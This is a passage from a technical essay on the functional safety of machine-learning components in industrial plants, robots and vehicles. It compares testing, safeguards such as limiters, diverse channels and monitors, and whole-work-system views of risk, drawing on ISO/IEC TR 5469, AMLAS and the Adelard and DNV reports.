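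The comparison also mixes two units. The 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per approach, but the limit is a number of failures per hour. Even assuming independence, the result meets the limit only if people rarely come within reach of the arm. At one approach an hour it does, but at ten an hour the rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the limit. To show by testing that the system meets the limit at one approach an hour, the team would need about 300,000 varied approaches without a miss.

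Three kinds of failure remain. The model misses people who are partly hidden, for instance behind a box they are carrying. It misses people in unusual postures, such as crouching or lying down, because most training pictures show people upright. It may also fail to recognise someone in a fire protection suit. The extra cameras help with the first kind, and the researchers chose the motion detector for the second. However, a worker who has collapsed beside the arm is in an unusual posture and not moving, so the model and the motion detector could both miss that person unless the system remembers that someone came in and did not leave. The paper gives no miss rate for the cameras, model and motion detector together, and the researchers say that testing the remedies will take another round of development.

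### Organising the evidence: AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a general method for this work in 2021, under the name AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each one produces evidence together with an argument for why the evidence is good enough. For the refuse lorry they might look like this:

1. Scope. The company describes the lift, the crew, the streets and the other safeguards, and decides which safety requirements fall to the model.
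2. Requirements. Engineers turn these into something they can test, e.g. that the model detects anyone within three metres of the lift in half a second, including at night and in rain.
3. Data. The developers show that their pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for those conditions.
4. Learning. They justify the type of model and the way they trained it.
5. Verification. Testers check it against the requirements with pictures the developers have not seen.
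6. Deployment. The company tests the model in the complete lorry and keeps checking that its assumptions still hold.

AMLAS makes gaps easier to find, since a missing set of night pictures shows up at the third stage. But the method does not set a pass mark, so the assessor still has to decide how many night pictures are enough.

### Trials count only within the operating domain

The first stage of AMLAS suggests the main objection to this view, which is that proof of a model depends on where the company will use it, because trials count only if their inputs match those at the actual site. Braband and Schäbe's own approach requires that the training environment be typical of the place of use and that every copy of the system operate in a similar environment.

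Suppose the lorry's supplier runs 3,000 trials by day in dry weather without a miss, and claims a miss rate below 0.001. In winter, one approach in five happens in the dark and the rain. If the model misses 5% of people then, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108

or more than ten times the claim. The supplier's trials were sound, and another 30,000 of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Sixty clean trials on wet nights would at least have supported a limit of 5% for those conditions.

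Even if the trial conditions match the plant at first, the match may not last. Drift is a change in the plant, the sensors or the inputs after training that makes a model less accurate. For example, the lens gets scratched, the crew receives new uniforms, or deposits in the reactor's pipes change the temperature pattern that the model learned. The model's code stays the same in each case, but the old trials no longer represent the conditions it runs in. A run-time monitor can warn of some of these changes. The IET guidance recommends regular monitoring, and repeating the original tests automatically whenever the model changes. But the repeated tests would not detect a scratched lens, because they use the old pictures.

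What a company has to prove, and how strictly, also depends on the site and the task. Ladkin argues that an adaptive controller must be accurate on every input in its operating range, whereas a model that answers queries needs to be accurate only on the queries the rest of the system will send it. Braband and Schäbe likewise set the required SIL by treating the system as a black box and asking what happens if it fails. They write that the consequences of a face recognition failure depend on which functions the result activates.

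Those who want the model proven can accept all of this and still insist on evidence, because engineers can use their knowledge of the site to choose test pictures but not to determine whether the model will pass. On a lorry with no other sensor, only the model can detect a person behind the vehicle, and no description of the street makes up for a failure to detect them. Testing the model can also improve the description of the site. The Fraunhofer researchers learned from the model's failures which postures and clothing mattered, and this determined what the other safeguards had to cover.

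The amount of evidence needed can depend on how much risk reduction the company claims for the model. If the lift has a reliable second sensor, the model might need a failure probability of only 0.1, for which 30 representative trials are enough statistically, though not enough for a SIL. The requirement to prove the model applies wherever a model performs a safety function. The reactor's model did not perform one when a separate limiter kept its set points in a safe range.

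## The view that the function and its safeguards decide the risk

The reactor's limiter made the unproven model's bad commands harmless. People who hold the second view generalise from cases like this and accept an unproven model wherever its errors cannot lead to a hazard. They first ask which valve, motor or brake the model's output can move, how far and how fast, and what else would have to fail before somebody got hurt.

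The view rests partly on doubts about whether anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component itself. Adelard considers it very unlikely, and expects companies to justify mainly the system around the component. For each hazard, a company can then claim that the system tolerates any failure of the component, that other equipment or people would stop the failure from doing harm, or that the remaining risk is justified because the component reduces a larger one.

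The last claim is the hardest to support, because it requires a figure for both risks. On a lorry that never had a detector, a camera that misses one person in fifty still detects the other forty-nine, but this is only a gain if the crew look behind the lorry as often as before. In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects opinion to shift on this point. He thinks that anyone who defends AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that some day he might have to explain why he did not use it.

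### Usage levels and technology classes

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged. That technical report is the source of the three technology classes in the draft of IEC 61508. The report combines those classes with six usage levels, which depend on how the AI relates to a safety function.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example |
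|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A camera model that blocks a bin lift |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that looks for faults in the system's sensors |
| B1 | Only in the development of a safety-related system, where the finished function can decide automatically | A model that writes code for a trip |
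| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions by the function | A model that helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller whose errors make a trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to separation and control of its behaviour | A model on a separate computer that writes monthly reports |

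AI technology is class I if existing methods can show that it has the properties a safety function needs, class II if additional methods are needed to show this, and class III if no known methods can. One component can contain technology from several classes. According to TR 5469, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be class II or III.

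The requirements depend on both the technology class and the usage level. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. At levels A1 to C, class II technology needs a suitable set of additional requirements, and no such set is known for class III. At level D the class makes no difference, and ordinary risk-reduction concepts are sufficient. Level D is also the only level that allows a model to keep learning in service. A company may therefore use a model that nobody can verify and that keeps changing, as long as it cannot affect a safety function.

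The person-detecting model from the refuse lorry could be at three of these levels:

- At A1, the model alone blocks the lift. If it misses someone, the lift can come down on them. The supplier needs additional methods if the model is class II, and has no accepted route if it is class III.
- At C, a laser scanner with its own controller blocks the lift, and the model sounds a warning when people approach, so that the scanner has to act less often. If the model misses someone, the scanner has to act once more.
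- At D, the model runs on a separate computer and counts passers-by for the council's planners. If it misses someone, the count is wrong.

The model and its miss rate are the same in all three. An assessor would need the lorry's wiring diagram to tell them apart, and one new cable from the computer to the lift's controller could move the model from D to A1.

Usage level is different from autonomy. At A1 the camera can only permit or block one movement, whereas a robot that plans all its own movements might be at C or D if it works behind a locked fence. The usage level also does not show how bad an accident would be. A model that stops a press and a model that stops a slow conveyor are both at A1, and the hazard analysis has to account for the difference. TR 5469 offers the scheme as an example, and its methods are not compulsory because it is a technical report.

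Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set out requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project record for Part 1, that part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Engineers are meant to apply Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2. The latest recorded step for any part is the end of the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* dates to 11 April 2026.

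### Hard limits on the output

According to TR 5469, it is better to build an architecture that tolerates failures than to improve only the AI. The simplest is a hard limit like the reactor's, sometimes called a safety cage, in which conventional software or hardware blocks or reduces any command outside a permitted range. Adelard notes that the limit can also be physical, such as a stop that prevents a valve from opening too far.

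A limiter keeps commands within a set range without checking whether they are right, so it protects against errors that nobody foresaw, including new ones introduced by retraining the model. But it lets through every wrong command inside the range, and Adelard expects that engineers will be able to show the whole range is safe only if the outputs are simple or there are physical constraints.

Limits also help little with detection. The lorry's camera model has two outputs, "block" and "permit", and the lift needs both to work. "Permit" is a normal command that becomes dangerous when somebody is standing by the lift, and a limiter would itself have to detect people to stop the command only in those cases.

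For moving equipment, a fixed range is often not enough, because the equipment does not respond at once. Suppose a model drives a site vehicle at up to 2 metres a second, and the brakes can reduce its speed by 1 metre a second every second. At speed v and braking rate a, the vehicle needs v²/2a to stop, which is 2 metres at full speed. A command to drive at full speed is harmless with 10 metres of clear road ahead and causes a collision with 1 metre. The limiter therefore has to calculate

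h = d − v² / 2a

where d is the distance to a fixed obstacle. As long as h is above zero, the vehicle can still stop in time. When h reaches zero, the limiter applies the brakes fully. From then on, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so h stays at zero and the vehicle comes to rest just as it reaches the obstacle. (A real limiter would brake earlier to allow for delays.)

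Control engineers call h a barrier function, and TR 5469 describes this method for systems that respond with a delay. The guarantee depends on the assumed worst case. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop, and a limiter set for a dry road will brake too late.

The same example shows why tight limits reduce performance. If the limiter has no distance sensor and an obstacle might appear half a metre ahead, it has to hold the vehicle to √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1 metre a second everywhere, even on an empty road, and every journey takes twice as long. According to TR 5469, limits that are too simple can make an AI component behave like the limiter itself. If the model always drives at the cap, the company could get the same result for less money by fixing the speed at 1 metre a second.

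Adelard describes this trade-off using a safe region, where the system causes no hazard, and an effective region, where the supplier has shown that the AI works well. The company needs an operating envelope that lies inside both, and either boundary can be hard to find when the data has many dimensions. Adelard also points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would cause no hazard. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning companies must reduce it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To meet that test, a company also has to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative.

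### A conventional trip beside an AI controller

A trip uses its own sensor to monitor the plant rather than the model's commands. If the temperature rises too far, the trip acts whether the cause is a bad command, a broken pump or a slow drift in the model's choices. It can therefore catch a harmful series of commands that a limiter has let through one by one.

A safeguard misses hazards that do not affect what it measures. A temperature trip gives no warning if the model adds an ingredient that produces toxic gas without heat. A safeguard can also act too late, because a hot vessel can keep heating after the feed has stopped. TR 5469 requires detection to leave enough time to reach a safe state.

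An AI controller can also make the trip act far more often than its designers assumed. A simple trip that develops a hidden fault once in fifty years, and that technicians test every year, fails one time in a hundred on average. If the plant needs the trip once in ten years, an accident follows about once in a thousand years. If a poor controller raises that to ten times a year, the plant will almost always need the trip between a hidden fault and the next test, so accidents will happen nearly as often as faults, about once in fifty years. A controller outside the safety function can therefore still belong at usage level C.

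### A diverse second channel

For detection tasks, a company can add a second detector that works differently, such as a laser scanner beside the camera, and let either one stop the machine. If each misses 5% of people and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases, or one in 400. False stops also increase, because a false alarm from either detector now halts the machine. The company could avoid this by stopping the machine only when both detectors agree, but then a miss by either one keeps the machine running, and the combined miss rate rises to almost 10%.

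TR 5469 lists ways to make two AI channels differ. The company can use different development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware, sensors or kinds of AI. It can also define the problem differently for each channel, for example by training one model to find people and another to recognise an empty floor. A second copy of the same model on a second computer protects only against a computer failure.

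### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor, according to whether they check the AI component's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. On the refuse lorry they might work like this:

| Monitor | What it checks | An error it could catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Light level, rain, a dirty lens | A street too dark for the camera | A crouching worker in good light |
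| Health | The model's confidence, or whether its answer changes when the picture changes slightly | An uncertain answer about a half-hidden worker | A confident wrong answer |
| Behaviour | The commands to the lift, against fixed rules | A command to lower the lift while the lorry is moving | A normal command to lower it onto someone the model missed |

An environment monitor is easy to build for a condition that one instrument can measure, but much of an operating domain cannot be measured that way. A specification might require "adequate lighting", but adequacy for the model is hard to reduce to a number, because one bright lamp can leave a worker in deep shadow. Developers can train a second model to recognise unfamiliar pictures, but it would also depend on the training data, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present. Changing the site may be more dependable.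 The company could install extra lamps over the loading area and a light sensor that disables the lift if they fail. It could also restrict the model to tested conditions, but the model would then lose much of its ability to deal with new ones.

Health monitors are weaker still as independent protection, because they generally run inside the AI component or depend on its results. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. It makes sense to stop the machine when confidence drops, but high confidence is weak evidence that the machine is safe to run.

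Adelard argues that a behaviour monitor can usually check only whether a command is within safe bounds, not whether it is correct, because if a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, the company would use it instead of the AI.

Answers that are hard to find but easy to check are an important exception. A model might propose hundreds of pipe layouts, and conventional software could calculate the stress in each one and reject the bad ones. Or the company could test a planned sequence of valve movements on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant, before sending it to the real valves. Adelard notes that even a very high failure rate may be acceptable in such uses. As long as the check is sound, the company loses only some computing time if 99 layouts in a hundred are useless.

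A monitor also needs something to switch to when it finds a problem. TR 5469 suggests switching to a safe conventional controller that performs less well, or turning off the power. Adelard doubts that a conventional system can take over an AI component's task and expects that a person will mostly have to do so, which raises the question of how reliably people take over. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the fallback often doesn't need to take over the task. For example, a conventional controller cannot sort mixed waste as well as a trained model, but it can stop the conveyor. The difficult cases are processes without a simple safe state, such as lifting a load over a walkway with a crane.

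### Collaborative applications in robotics

The same reasoning extends beyond process plants to industrial robots. For years, manufacturers sold some arms as "collaborative robots", which suggested that the arm itself was safe around people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, uses the term "collaborative application" instead, because the danger depends on the speed, the tool, the workpiece and the layout.

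Suppose a robot arm presses against a worker with a force of 100 newtons. Through a padded gripper with a contact area of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the arm is holding a metal sheet whose edge touches the worker over 0.1 square centimetres, the pressure is a hundred times as high. Doubling the arm's speed quadruples the energy of an impact. In open space the arm may push a hand aside, but it can crush the hand against a wall.

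Whether the arm stops in time also depends on the layout. A worker who walks at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in the half-second that a camera, controller and brake might need to stop the arm. If workers come round a shelf half a metre from the arm, they can reach the arm before it stops, even if the camera detects every one of them.

Suppose a trained model chooses how a robot arm picks parts out of a bin, and a conventional safety controller limits the arm's speed and force. The company then switches from cardboard boxes to metal sheets. The model may handle both equally well, and its usage level stays the same, but the old speed and force limits may no longer protect people nearby. The company would discover this by reassessing the application, not by retesting the model's accuracy.

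In the Fraunhofer production hall, the arm stops for people but not for vehicles. The model is at A1 because the decision to stop depends on it. A fence with an interlocked gate could take over that function. The model's misses would then delay production instead of injuring people, but workers could no longer walk freely through the area, which the model was meant to allow.

### Common-cause failure

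The main objection to this view is that the safeguards may be less independent than they appear. A common-cause failure is one in which a single fault disables several safeguards together. Engineers often describe it with a factor β, the share of one channel's failures that affect the other channel too. If each of two similar channels fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

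P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both fail, if each fails 5% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If one failure in ten is common to both channels, the better pair fails eleven times as often as you would calculate by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. Shared faults then account for most of the risk, and adding a third similar channel with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

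Shared sensors are the most obvious source of such faults. Suppose the site vehicle's model and its limiter read the same distance sensor, which shows 10 metres when an obstacle is 1 metre away. The model keeps driving at full speed. The limiter calculates h as 10 − 2 = 8 metres and allows that speed, so it gives no protection even though its formula and software are correct.

Shared training data are harder to spot. Two teams could build different networks from the same pictures, and if those pictures contain few crouching workers, both networks may miss crouching workers. Even separately collected pictures can lack the same rare postures. The company can measure the overlap in the models' misses by running both on the same test cases. If each model misses 50 people in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both would be expected to miss the same two or three people. If both miss the same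 20, the pair misses 2% of people instead of 0.25%.

Software can also link the channels. Two models may fail together because they run on the same computer and it freezes, or because both receive the same faulty update. TR 5469 gives a software partition, such as a sandbox or a hypervisor, as an example of the separation needed for level D. The claim that the AI cannot affect a safety function then depends on the partition, so engineers have to verify it to the standard the safety function requires.

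Defenders of the view reply that these are design faults that physical separation and diversity can remove. For the site vehicle, they would give the limiter its own controller, power supply and distance sensor, with the sensor being of a different type. A bumper switch that cuts the motor would add a channel that needs no distance measurement, although at full speed it would act too late to prevent an impact. The reply is most convincing when the safeguard works on a different physical principle and contains no trained model, as with a relief valve, which a bad training set cannot keep shut.

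The argument is less convincing for two AI channels. Different teams and data make common errors less likely, but nobody can calculate from a list of differences how often both models will fail together. TR 5469 notes that there are many measures of diversity, and advises developers to support a claim of independence with verification and simulation. Since n trials without a miss support a miss rate of about 3/n, supporting a combined miss rate of 0.001 takes about 3,000 representative approaches without a common miss, the same number a single model would need. The second AI channel may well make the machine safer, but the company still has to do the testing that the first view requires.

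Physical separation also leaves the AI component connected to the plant through the operator. Adelard gives the example of a component that searches a plant's logs for patterns but cannot trip the system. The component cannot affect safety directly, but its diagnosis is read by an operator who can.

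## The view that the whole work system decides the risk

On the third view, accidents arise from how people, equipment and organisation interact, so an AI component can help cause one even if it only provides information. Suppose a pump keeps stopping on low oil pressure during a night shift. The operator uses a model to search the maintenance logs and finds that the usual cause is a faulty pressure sensor. The operator bypasses the sensor and restarts the pump. This time the oil pressure really is low, and the bearings overheat and start a fire.

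To find the danger, somebody would have had to learn that technicians write "sensor replaced" in the log whenever they can't find a fault, that the company had taken the second operator off the night shift, and that operators have to justify every hour of lost production. The danger would not have shown up in a test of the model, which might have found that its diagnoses are right 95% of the time, or in the wiring diagram, which would have shown no connection between the model and the pump.

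### The AI-modulated system

Adelard calls this larger unit the AI-modulated system. It includes the people and equipment that work with an AI component, as well as earlier activities that determine how the component behaves, such as collecting training data. Adelard avoids the more common "AI-enabled" because the term assumes a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated. Adelard's description of the system lists 33 elements in four groups, and a few elements appear in two groups.

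| Group | Examples of elements | What to find out about the log-search model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall system | Requirements, suppliers, cloud services, the people who accept the system into use | Which decisions did the company buy it to support? |
| AI design | Training data, developers, testers, task and role analysis | Do the log entries record the cause of a fault or only the repair? |
| Operation | Operators, user interface, sensors, people who enter data, people nearby | Can the operator see which entries a diagnosis rests on? |
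| Outside influences | Regulators, ethical frameworks, the public | Do any rules restrict sensor bypasses? |

Several people besides the operator influence the outcome. The buyer decides which model the company gets and what it has to do. The developers choose the training data, which comes from logs that technicians fill in. A maintenance team that fits a different type of sensor changes the model's inputs, and the manager who sets staffing levels decides whether the operator has time to check a diagnosis.

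Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its tasks and roles, before the AI component. A task analysis breaks a job into steps and lists what each step requires. A role analysis sets out who is responsible for each decision. For the pump, the task analysis would show that the operator has to tell a sensor fault from a real loss of oil, and can do so by walking five minutes to check the oil level.

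The order matters because whether an output counts as a failure often depends on how people use it. "Usually a faulty sensor" is a fair summary of the logs for an engineer ordering next year's spare parts, but a dangerous answer for an operator about to restart a pump. Once the engineers know about the second use, they can write a requirement for it, for example that the model always list any cause that would make a restart dangerous, however rare.

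Roles also matter when something goes wrong. Adelard distinguishes between noticing a possible error, reporting it, finding its cause, stopping the harm and correcting the system. An operator on a night shift may notice that the model's diagnoses look odd, but perhaps only the supplier can find out why, and its office is closed until morning. Somebody on site therefore needs the authority to take the model out of use until the supplier can investigate. Adelard also warns that companies often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone held responsible for errors that are hard to spot.

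Adelard acknowledges a weakness in the approach. Task analysis needs an accurate description of how the equipment behaves and clear criteria for success, and a trained model often comes with neither. Analysts can describe how the operator should respond to a wrong diagnosis, but they can't list all the wrong diagnoses the operator will encounter.

### Barrier management in the Norwegian offshore industry

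Norwegian oil and gas companies already have a way to include people and organisation in safety analysis. They manage major accident risk through barriers, which are measures that prevent an accident or limit the harm. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) at DNV apply this approach to AI in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil. A barrier can have technical elements (equipment), operational elements (actions people must carry out) and organisational elements (people with defined roles and the right expertise). For a gas leak on a platform, for example, the detector and the shutdown valve are technical elements, releasing the pressure by hand is an operational element, and the trained operator on duty is an organisational element.

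Engineers often draw barriers on a bow-tie diagram, with the causes of an unwanted event on the left, the event in the middle and its consequences on the right. In the DNV version for AI, the event is an unsafe operating condition that the AI's data or commands have created. The left side might show poor training data or a software error, and the right side shows measures such as a manual override, an independent shutdown, or keeping people out of the area.

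Except for keeping people away, these measures only help if a person or another system detects the unsafe condition in time and without relying on the AI. Markussen and colleagues expect this to be the main difficulty in many cases, because a model may not raise an alarm in a situation it was not trained for. Suppose a model advises a crane operator on lifting a load from a ship to a platform, and its estimate of the ship's movement is wrong in an unusual swell. If the operator doesn't notice the error, they won't use the emergency stop.

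To notice such an error, the operator may have to interpret raw measurements. Markussen and colleagues therefore think that understanding the process deeply is usually more useful than understanding how the AI works. But the measurements can also be misleading if they pass through faulty software, so a company that introduces AI advice may have to replace a manual shutdown with an automatic one that has its own sensors. Here, analyzing the whole work system leads to the kind of safeguard that supporters of the second view would choose.

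In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the energy company Equinor, describe three roles for AI in barrier management. AI can itself be a technical barrier element, for instance by shutting down equipment. It can monitor the condition of other technical elements. It can also help people carry out safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the state of a plant when many alarms reach the control room at once.

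The system in the alarm example could fail for technical, human and organisational reasons. The developers may have had plenty of data from normal operation but very little from emergencies. Operators may trust the diagnosis too much, or ignore it. The company may not have settled who decides when the model's diagnosis differs from the shift supervisor's, or budgeted for updating the model. More accurate diagnoses would solve only the technical problem.

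An advisory model can also weaken a barrier if it leads a company to test equipment less often. Markussen and colleagues point out that a company might cite continuous monitoring as a reason to do so. In the reactor calculation, a model that only contributed to a monthly maintenance report left the risk unchanged. But if managers use the report to justify testing the trip every three years instead of every year, the trip's average probability of failure rises from 0.01 to 0.03, by the formula PFD ≈ λT / 2, and the vessel bursts three times as often. If they do the same with the relief valve, the risk rises to roughly nine times its original level, although the two safeguards are still technically independent.

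The managers might reply that the model finds hidden faults between tests. If it finds a share c of them as soon as they arise, and technicians repair them at once, the average probability of failure is about

PFD ≈ (1 − c) × λT / 2

Testing every three years is then as good as testing every year only if c is at least two thirds. That may be realistic for a sensor that sends data all the time. A shutdown valve that has not moved for years gives the model much less data, and moving it is the surest way to find out whether it is stuck.

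### A language model in risk assessment

Automatic writing of health and safety documents made up a quarter of the uses in HSE's survey. *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, includes risk assessment tools based on generative AI among its examples.

Suppose a company sends an assessor to walk round each of its warehouses and talk to the staff. It now has a language model that can produce a risk assessment from a written description of the site. The model could draft the assessment before the visit, check the assessor's findings afterwards, or replace the visit.

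This example uses assumed figures to show why the order matters. A warehouse has 30 hazards. Twenty are common hazards that any guide would mention, such as reversing forklift trucks. The other ten are local hazards that no document mentions, such as a fire exit that pallets block every Friday. An assessor without AI finds 80% of each kind, which is 16 common hazards and 8 local ones. The model lists 19 of the common hazards and none of the local ones, and the assessor would find the common hazard it misses.

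| Order of work | Common hazards found (of 20) | Local hazards found (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit without AI | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Draft before the visit, assessor as attentive as before | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Draft before the visit, assessor mainly confirms the draft | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Visit first, then a check by the model | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Draft instead of a visit | 19 | 0 | 19 |

If the draft had no effect on the assessor's attention, drafting first and checking afterwards would find the same 28 hazards. But the assessor may spend the visit confirming what is on the list. The total would then be 24, the same as without AI, so a company that only counted hazards would notice no change, even though the assessor would miss five local hazards instead of two. The drop from eight local hazards found to five is a guess, and the company would need a trial to measure it.

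When the model drafts the hazard list first, the assessor can spot hazards that don't belong on it, such as an acid store that the warehouse doesn't have. The assessor tends to miss hazards the model left out, because nothing on the list points to them.

Using the model to check the assessment afterwards shows hazards the assessor missed. It also gives a rough measure of how thorough the assessor was with common hazards, because the assessor had already found 15 of the 19 real hazards the model lists. However, the assessor has left the site by then and may have to go back to find out whether a hazard the model added is real.

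The check is independent only if the model works from the site description rather than the assessor's notes. If the notes wrongly record a guard on the conveyor, a model that summarises them will repeat the error. Adelard sees a possible benefit in an AI component that alerts a person when its result differs from theirs, particularly in complex or monotonous tasks, but expects the person to make the final decision.

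Replacing the visit hides the most hazards, because the company loses its only source of information about local ones. The document covers the common hazards so well that readers can't tell the local ones are missing. If the company does this at forty similar warehouses, it misses about 400 local hazards.

Markussen and colleagues expect companies to use AI for many other documents, including work and test procedures, and warn that human checks on them may become too weak. They used a language model for their own report and say that people reviewed everything in the final version.

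HSE is collecting evidence on how professionals use such tools, and in March 2026 its *Health and safety updates* invited engineers and safety specialists to complete a survey about AI in their decisions. The survey can show how common each order of work is, but not how many hazards people miss with each one. To measure that, researchers would have to send several teams to the same site, with and without AI, and compare their findings with an agreed list of hazards.

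### How use changes after approval

A company may approve software that drafts assessments before the site visit, and discover two years later that its assessors rarely visit sites any more. Suppose an assessor used to complete three assessments a week and spend four hours at each site. Because the drafts save time at the desk, the manager raises the target to six a week. The assessor cuts each visit to two hours, and later replaces some visits with video calls. The software has not changed, so nothing prompts the company to review its approval.

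Advice can turn into control in a similar way. When a maintenance model first goes into service, an engineer reviews each recommendation. After a year of good results, planners start copying the recommendations straight into the work schedule. By Adelard's definition, the model is no longer at the advice level, because nobody actively accepts its recommendations.

The company can use its own records to check whether the engineer is catching the model's errors. If 50 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the engineer has rejected two, at least 48 wrong recommendations have been accepted.

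Adelard suggests several reasons people rely too much on a model. They may have seen it succeed mainly on easy cases, or still trust it because of past results after drift has made it less accurate. They may also assume it has an understanding it lacks, and use it for tasks on which nobody has assessed it. Markussen and colleagues add that people who use language models for everyday office work may stop noticing their flaws and carry that habit into riskier work. They describe operators who accept nearly all of a system's proposals as trained "button pushers" who gradually lose the ability to supervise it.

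Loss of skill makes the problem harder to correct. According to Adelard, operators who take responsibility for an AI component's output need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. A junior assessor who has only corrected drafts gets little practice examining an unfamiliar site, and the senior assessors who learned without AI will eventually retire. If the company has also cut its team from six assessors to three, it can't easily return to its old way of working when the model turns out to be unreliable.

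How often this happens is unclear. Respondents to HSE's survey said they worried about over-reliance and loss of skill, but the survey did not measure either.

A company can guard against creep by writing the working conditions into the approval. For the warehouses, it might set a minimum time on site, a maximum number of assessments per person, and a minimum number that each person must do without AI every year. Adelard recommends deciding in advance when to repeat the risk analysis, and breaching any of these limits could be one reason to do so.

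### Pass or fail criteria

Critics can argue that an analysis this broad gives engineers nothing definite to test. Adelard's 33 elements form 528 pairs, and each company has to work out for itself which pairs interact. Safety culture and time pressure have no numerical failure limit like the one for a SIL 2 function. Two competent assessors could visit the same warehouse and disagree about whether its staff rely too heavily on the model. It is also easy to blame the organisation after an accident, because almost every company has weaknesses that are visible in hindsight.

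Ringstad and colleagues make a similar complaint about the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They describe it as a huge table with hundreds of entries and argue that companies can hardly comply with anything so detailed in practice. They are just as critical of approaches that only test a model's predictions under laboratory-like conditions.

They propose including AI in the barrier management that companies already carry out. Engineers then examine how the AI affects the barriers on a particular installation, which shortens the list considerably. The engineers can also start from the barriers' existing performance requirements.

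At the reactor, for example, the operator has to stop the feed after an alarm. The company could run unannounced simulator drills in which the AI component gives a wrong diagnosis. The operator would pass by stopping the feed within ten minutes. By the 3/n rule, thirty passes in thirty varied drills would support an upper limit of 0.1 on the probability of failure. For the warehouses, a second assessor could repeat one assessment in twenty without AI, and the company could suspend the drafting tool if the first assessor had missed a serious hazard.

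Criteria like these cover only the interactions that somebody thought to examine. Methods such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback, make the search for interactions more structured. But Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that practical tools for their approach still need work, and they describe it without testing it on an installation. Adelard likewise lists the skills operators need, and a set of prompts for finding AI hazards, as subjects for future research.

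The other two views have the same problem whenever they rely on a person. The risk differed fivefold depending on whether the reactor's operator was still alert or only watching, and neither a test of the model nor a wiring diagram could have shown which was the case.

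## Can a human operator be counted as a safeguard?

Layer of protection analysis normally counts an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1, provided that the operator has enough time, clear instructions and feedback. These conditions are the same for an operator who has run a reactor all shift and one who has watched a model run it.

There are good reasons to rely on people. An operator may know things the model has no sensor for, such as that a contractor is working on the pump today or that a gauge has read two degrees high since Tuesday. The operator can press the emergency stop whatever the model recommends. People can also deal with events that no procedure covers. In March 2011, for example, a tsunami knocked out most of the cooling at Fukushima Daini, a nuclear power station near the one that melted down. The staff laid about nine kilometres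 of power cable by hand in little more than a day and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks are mostly rare and difficult, and the operator has less practice for them because automation has taken over the routine work that used to provide it. If a reactor model needs an operator to intervene once a year and five operators share the shifts, each faces a real upset about once in five years.

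Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a model in an emergency has no time for this. Operators can't watch the screens all day either. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happened.

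An operator also cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it happens if the computer uses more measurements than a person can and decides faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the job by hand, but their successors would not have. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

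The two arguments are compatible because the staff at Daini knew their plant well and had many hours to respond, whereas the operator of a reactor that has lost its cooling may have ten minutes.

### A time budget for one alarm

To prevent a runaway, the operator has to notice the alarm, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. If any step fails, the safeguard fails. Even an operator who manages each of the four steps 97 times in a hundred fails overall with a probability of

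1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.11

which is slightly worse than the usual credit.

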